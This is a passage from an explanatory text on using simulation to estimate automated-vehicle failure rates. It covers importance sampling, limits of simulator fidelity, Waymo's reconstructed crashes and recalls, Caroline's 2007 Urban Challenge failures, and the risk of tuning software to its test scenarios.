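Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a gap of less than 5 metres, and the software fails in 30% of these cases and in no others. The true probability of failure is 0.00003, so random tests would produce about one failure in 33,000 runs. The team instead gives half its tests a gap of less than 5 metres. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. About 150 of 1,000 tests fail, so the estimate is 150 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00003, with a typical error of 7.5%. Random tests would need almost 6 million runs to be as precise.

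Zhao, Lam and colleagues measured a similar gain in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2017). They modelled how human drivers cut in, using recordings from a University of Michigan project, and estimated how often cutting in front of an automated vehicle would lead to a near miss, a crash or an injury. Their program chose test settings by repeatedly shifting the tests towards the cases that had gone wrong. It needed 2,000 to 20,000 times less simulated driving than ordinary sampling. However, the automated vehicle was a simplified model, and the study covered only one type of crash.

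The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the team is mistaken about which cases are dangerous. In the example, suppose the software also fails in one of every 10,000 cut-ins with a larger gap. Because larger gaps are common, the true probability of failure would be about 0.00013, more than four times the estimate. But there is a 95% chance that the 500 tests with larger gaps would reveal no failure, and the calculated error would still be small. Apollo failed in this way when it behaved safely at the calculated limit of 59.5 metres but crashed when merging with 90 metres of room. Some tests should therefore always use cases chosen as often as they occur in real traffic.

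### Allowing for failures that the simulator misses

All these estimates describe how often the software fails in the simulator. Suppose it passes 10,000 simulated tests without a failure. The rule above bounds its simulated failure rate at 3 / 10,000 = 0.0003. If the simulator reproduces only a share *s* of the failures that would occur on the road, the simulated failure rate is at least *s* times the true one, so

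true failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate / *s*.

In the *SimFusion* experiments, a simple simulator reproduced 11.3% of the failures that one driving system had in a more detailed simulator. If *s* were also 0.113 on the road, the bound would be 0.0003 / 0.113 ≈ 0.0027. The 10,000 passes would then rule out a failure rate above about one in 380, instead of one in 3,300. The team would need about 88,000 passes to restore the original bound.

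This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The 10,000 tests are independent, and each situation is as common in them as on the road.
- The simulator is equally likely to reproduce failures of this software in these situations.
- The share of 11.3% is exact.
- The detailed simulator shows what would happen on the road.

The last two are especially doubtful. Only about ten scenarios in the experiment failed in both simulators, so the share could easily be half or twice as large. With the 25.4% reported for the other driving system, the bound would be 0.0012. The detailed simulator is also a questionable reference. Sorokin and colleagues ran CARLA with time steps of 0.15 seconds and otherwise default settings, under which its physics falls behind when steps are longer than 0.1 seconds. The figure of 0.0027 therefore shows how strongly missed failures weaken the evidence, but it should not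 be used as a correction for a real car.

Extra tests also cannot reveal types of failure that the simulator never reproduces. If it gives every road the grip of dry asphalt, the share of skidding failures it reproduces is zero, and even a million passed tests put no bound on the rate of those failures on the road. A team should therefore estimate *s* separately for different kinds of failure, using faults found on the track and the road.

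The Apollo track tests at GoMentum Station cannot provide such an estimate, because the researchers used the simulator's predictions to choose which cases to drive.

### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Developers usually present simulated results as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use, together with the evidence for each step. Simulated tests might support the claim that the vehicle reacts well to other drivers' mistakes, while track tests support claims about its brakes.

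Waymo has published several such studies. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company operated. They then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started it. In the 39 simulations where it replaced a driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

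Many fatal crashes begin with somebody speeding, driving drunk or running a red light. Software that follows the traffic rules avoids these crashes without any special skill, so the perfect score in the 52 simulations is limited evidence of how well it drives. The 39 responses are a better test, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for the share of crashes avoided is wide, from about 67% to 91%.

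A collection of human crashes also leaves out mistakes that people rarely make. For example, the software might misread a row of traffic cones that almost every driver understands, and ten years of police files on fatal crashes might not include that situation. The study can therefore show that the software would have prevented many of the recorded crashes, but not how many new ones it would cause.

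Waymo also uses simulated collision-avoidance tests to decide whether its software is ready for release. Kusano and colleagues describe them in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). The scenarios come from human crash data, the company's own test drives and experts' knowledge of where the cars will operate. In each, another road user creates a conflict that requires urgent braking or swerving. The software has to do at least as well as a model of a sober driver who is always watching the road.

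This standard is demanding because many real crashes involve drivers who are distracted, tired or drunk. In a related study of reconstructed fatal crashes, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The software also reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver. The study had few fatal crashes to reconstruct, so the difference in collisions is only a handful of cases. Waymo also chose the scenarios, built the simulator and designed the model driver, so outsiders have to trust its judgement on all three.

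### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo also has a large amount of real driving data to compare with these simulations. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

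The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their bound would apply only if nobody had died in a crash involving one of the cars, whoever was at fault, and the software had stayed the same throughout. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo constantly changes its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because the distance is well above the 161 million miles needed to detect even a 20% improvement.

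Despite this record, Waymo's cars failed repeatedly in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the regulator, describes 13 of these failures. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes.

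Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. An update improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and allowed its remote staff to help more. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

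Sataua reports that three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

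The recall report does not mention simulation, so readers cannot tell from it whether Waymo had simulated these situations or what the results were. If the fault lay in the software's priorities, a test with an object list could in principle have exposed it, provided the list included cones and closed lanes. If the software failed to recognise the zone, the test would have needed realistic sensor data. The collision-avoidance tests that Kusano and colleagues describe would probably not have covered either fault, because a car can enter a closed lane without anyone else making a mistake. Waymo may well have had other tests that covered them.

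The incidents also show why the statistics above require independent tests. All 13 happened on three days, because many cars with the same software encountered the same kinds of closure. A fleet can drive a million freeway miles without trouble and then fail seven times in one day. For this type of fault, the number of different construction zones the cars have encountered measures experience better than the number of miles driven.

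Other faults have been discovered on the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the company found this event by monitoring its cars in service. The recall covered software from the release of 20 August until the release of 5 November, which shows how briefly one version may be on the road.

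Another recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Waymo has used its world model to generate a flooded street, but outsiders can't tell from this how thoroughly the company has tested a particular release on flooded streets.

### What happened to Caroline in 2007

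A closer comparison is possible for the autonomous car Caroline, because its team described both the simulator and the failures. During qualification for the Urban Challenge, Caroline was one of three cars to complete a long course with obstacles and parking spaces within the time limit. Rauskolb and colleagues also report that it did less well at other points in qualification and in the final.

About 2.5 kilometres into the final, Caroline came up behind a line of stopped cars, apparently classified the last one as a stationary obstacle, tried to pass it, and got stuck in a bank of earth beside the road. After 11.4 kilometres, it failed to give way to MIT's car, Talos, while turning left across oncoming traffic. The team could not find the reason in the log files, and suspected either the front sensors or the decision software. Later, the two cars collided, which bent the mounting of Caroline's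 laser scanners. The detailed logs of the collision were missing. The organisers then withdrew Caroline after 16.4 kilometres.

Caroline's team reproduced the fault with the barriers in its simulator after the event. The other answers in this table are inferences from how the simulator worked:

| What went wrong | Could a test with an object list have shown it? |
|---|---|
| Took barriers beside the course for obstacles and drove into the opposite lane | Yes, if somebody had placed barriers that close to the lane |
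| Stayed in the start chute because of GPS jitter | Yes, if the simulated position had kept jittering while the car waited |
| Tried to pass a line of stopped cars and got stuck | The decision to pass, yes, but not getting stuck, because the simulated car followed its path exactly |
| Failed to give way to Talos | Yes if the decision software was at fault, but not if the sensors had missed Talos |
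| Collided with Talos | Perhaps, with another vehicle that behaved as Talos did |
| Roof scanners lost communication, and a computer froze twice | No, because the harness replaced this equipment |

Even if the sensors missed Talos, testers could have simulated that fault by deleting an oncoming car from the object list for a few seconds. This would have shown how the decision software reacted, but not what caused the fault.

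The team could have run several of these tests in the simulator it already had, but someone needed to think of the situations first. It could run thousands of simulated tests on each new version every night, yet the organisers had to stop the car three times in 16.4 kilometres. Passing many tests of situations a team expects is weak evidence that the software will handle unexpected ones.

### Situations that nobody has listed

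Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, develops this objection in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). He argues that if drivers can meet a very large number of different surprises on the road, each extremely rare, developers cannot make a car safe enough just by driving it and fixing failures as they occur.

Suppose two cars each meet an average of ten dangerous surprises per million miles. The first car faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring on average once per million miles. After a million miles, its developers will have seen about 63% of the kinds, and fixing those lowers the failure rate by the same proportion. The second car faces 1,000 kinds, each occurring on average once per 100 million miles. Its developers also see about ten surprises in a million miles, nearly all of different kinds, but fixing them lowers the failure rate by only about 1%.

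A simulator contains only situations that come from its developers, their recordings or a generative model, so it doesn't solve this problem by itself. Koopman argues that cars also need to detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe anyway. Testers can check part of this ability in simulation, for example by adding an object that the software has never encountered and requiring the car to slow down or stop.

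Defenders of simulation can reply that other methods have the same weakness. A test track contains only what somebody has put there, and a million-mile road test would miss most of the second car's surprises. Once a surprise occurs anywhere in a fleet, developers can simulate thousands of variations of it and rerun them on every later version of the software. Kusano and colleagues also argue that, after more than ten years of road testing, Waymo's collection of conflicts started by other road users is becoming representative of those in the areas where its cars operate.

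That argument is plausible for familiar streets, but developers have to make it again whenever their cars start driving somewhere new. Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving, and the construction-zone incidents began in April 2026.

Developers can estimate how incomplete their collection is. They sort the surprises from the road into kinds and count how many kinds have occurred only once. According to a formula known as the *Good–Turing estimate*,

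chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds that have occurred once / all surprises so far.

If a fleet has recorded 200 surprises and 60 kinds have occurred only once, about 30% of future surprises will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes the cars keep driving in the same areas and conditions. It also depends on how finely the developers sort the surprises, because hardly any two are exactly alike. But if the share stays high after millions of miles, the collection is clearly not approaching completeness.

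### Tuning the software to its tests

Critics also point out that software can get better at its tests without getting much safer. Suppose a new version would fail in 2% of all the situations it meets, for many different reasons. The team runs 1,000 scenarios, and 20 fail. Programmers fix those failures one by one until every scenario passes. If the fixes were narrow, the software might still fail in 1.5% of new situations. The 3 / *n* rule would give an upper bound of 0.3%, but it does not apply because the programmers used the same scenarios to change the software.

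Caroline's qualification shows how this can happen even with a real car. The team changed the software or its settings after each failed attempt at the merging course, and passed on the fifth attempt with about eight perfect rounds. Eight rounds without a mistake are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31% per round. A few days later, Caroline failed to give way to Talos. Nobody knows whether the adjustments contributed to that failure, but passing a familiar course on the final attempt was weak evidence of how the car would behave on a new one.

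The usual approach is to divide the scenarios into two collections. Programmers use the first freely, and it is useful for fixing known failures and checking that old faults do not return. They never see the second, which is used only to judge finished versions, so it alone can support a claim about the failure rate.

Reusing the hidden collection also weakens the evidence it provides. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, a version has only a 5% chance of passing 1,000 hidden tests. But if the team tries ten equally good versions, each with different faults, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A team that releases this version and reports only its result makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. With ten attempts, a safe upper bound on the failure rate after passing *n* tests is about 5.3 / *n* instead of 3 / *n*, because keeping the total chance of being misled to 5% allows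 only 0.5% for each attempt.

Defenders of simulation have a good reply to this problem. A simulator can generate a fresh set of 1,000 situations from a new random seed after the programmers have finished the software, whereas building such a set on a test track would take months. Ideally, an outside assessor would choose the seed.

Testing in new scenarios does not reveal whether programmers have tuned the software to the simulator itself, for example to simulated drivers who always brake to make room. To detect this, the team has to change the traffic model or watch how the car merges among human drivers.
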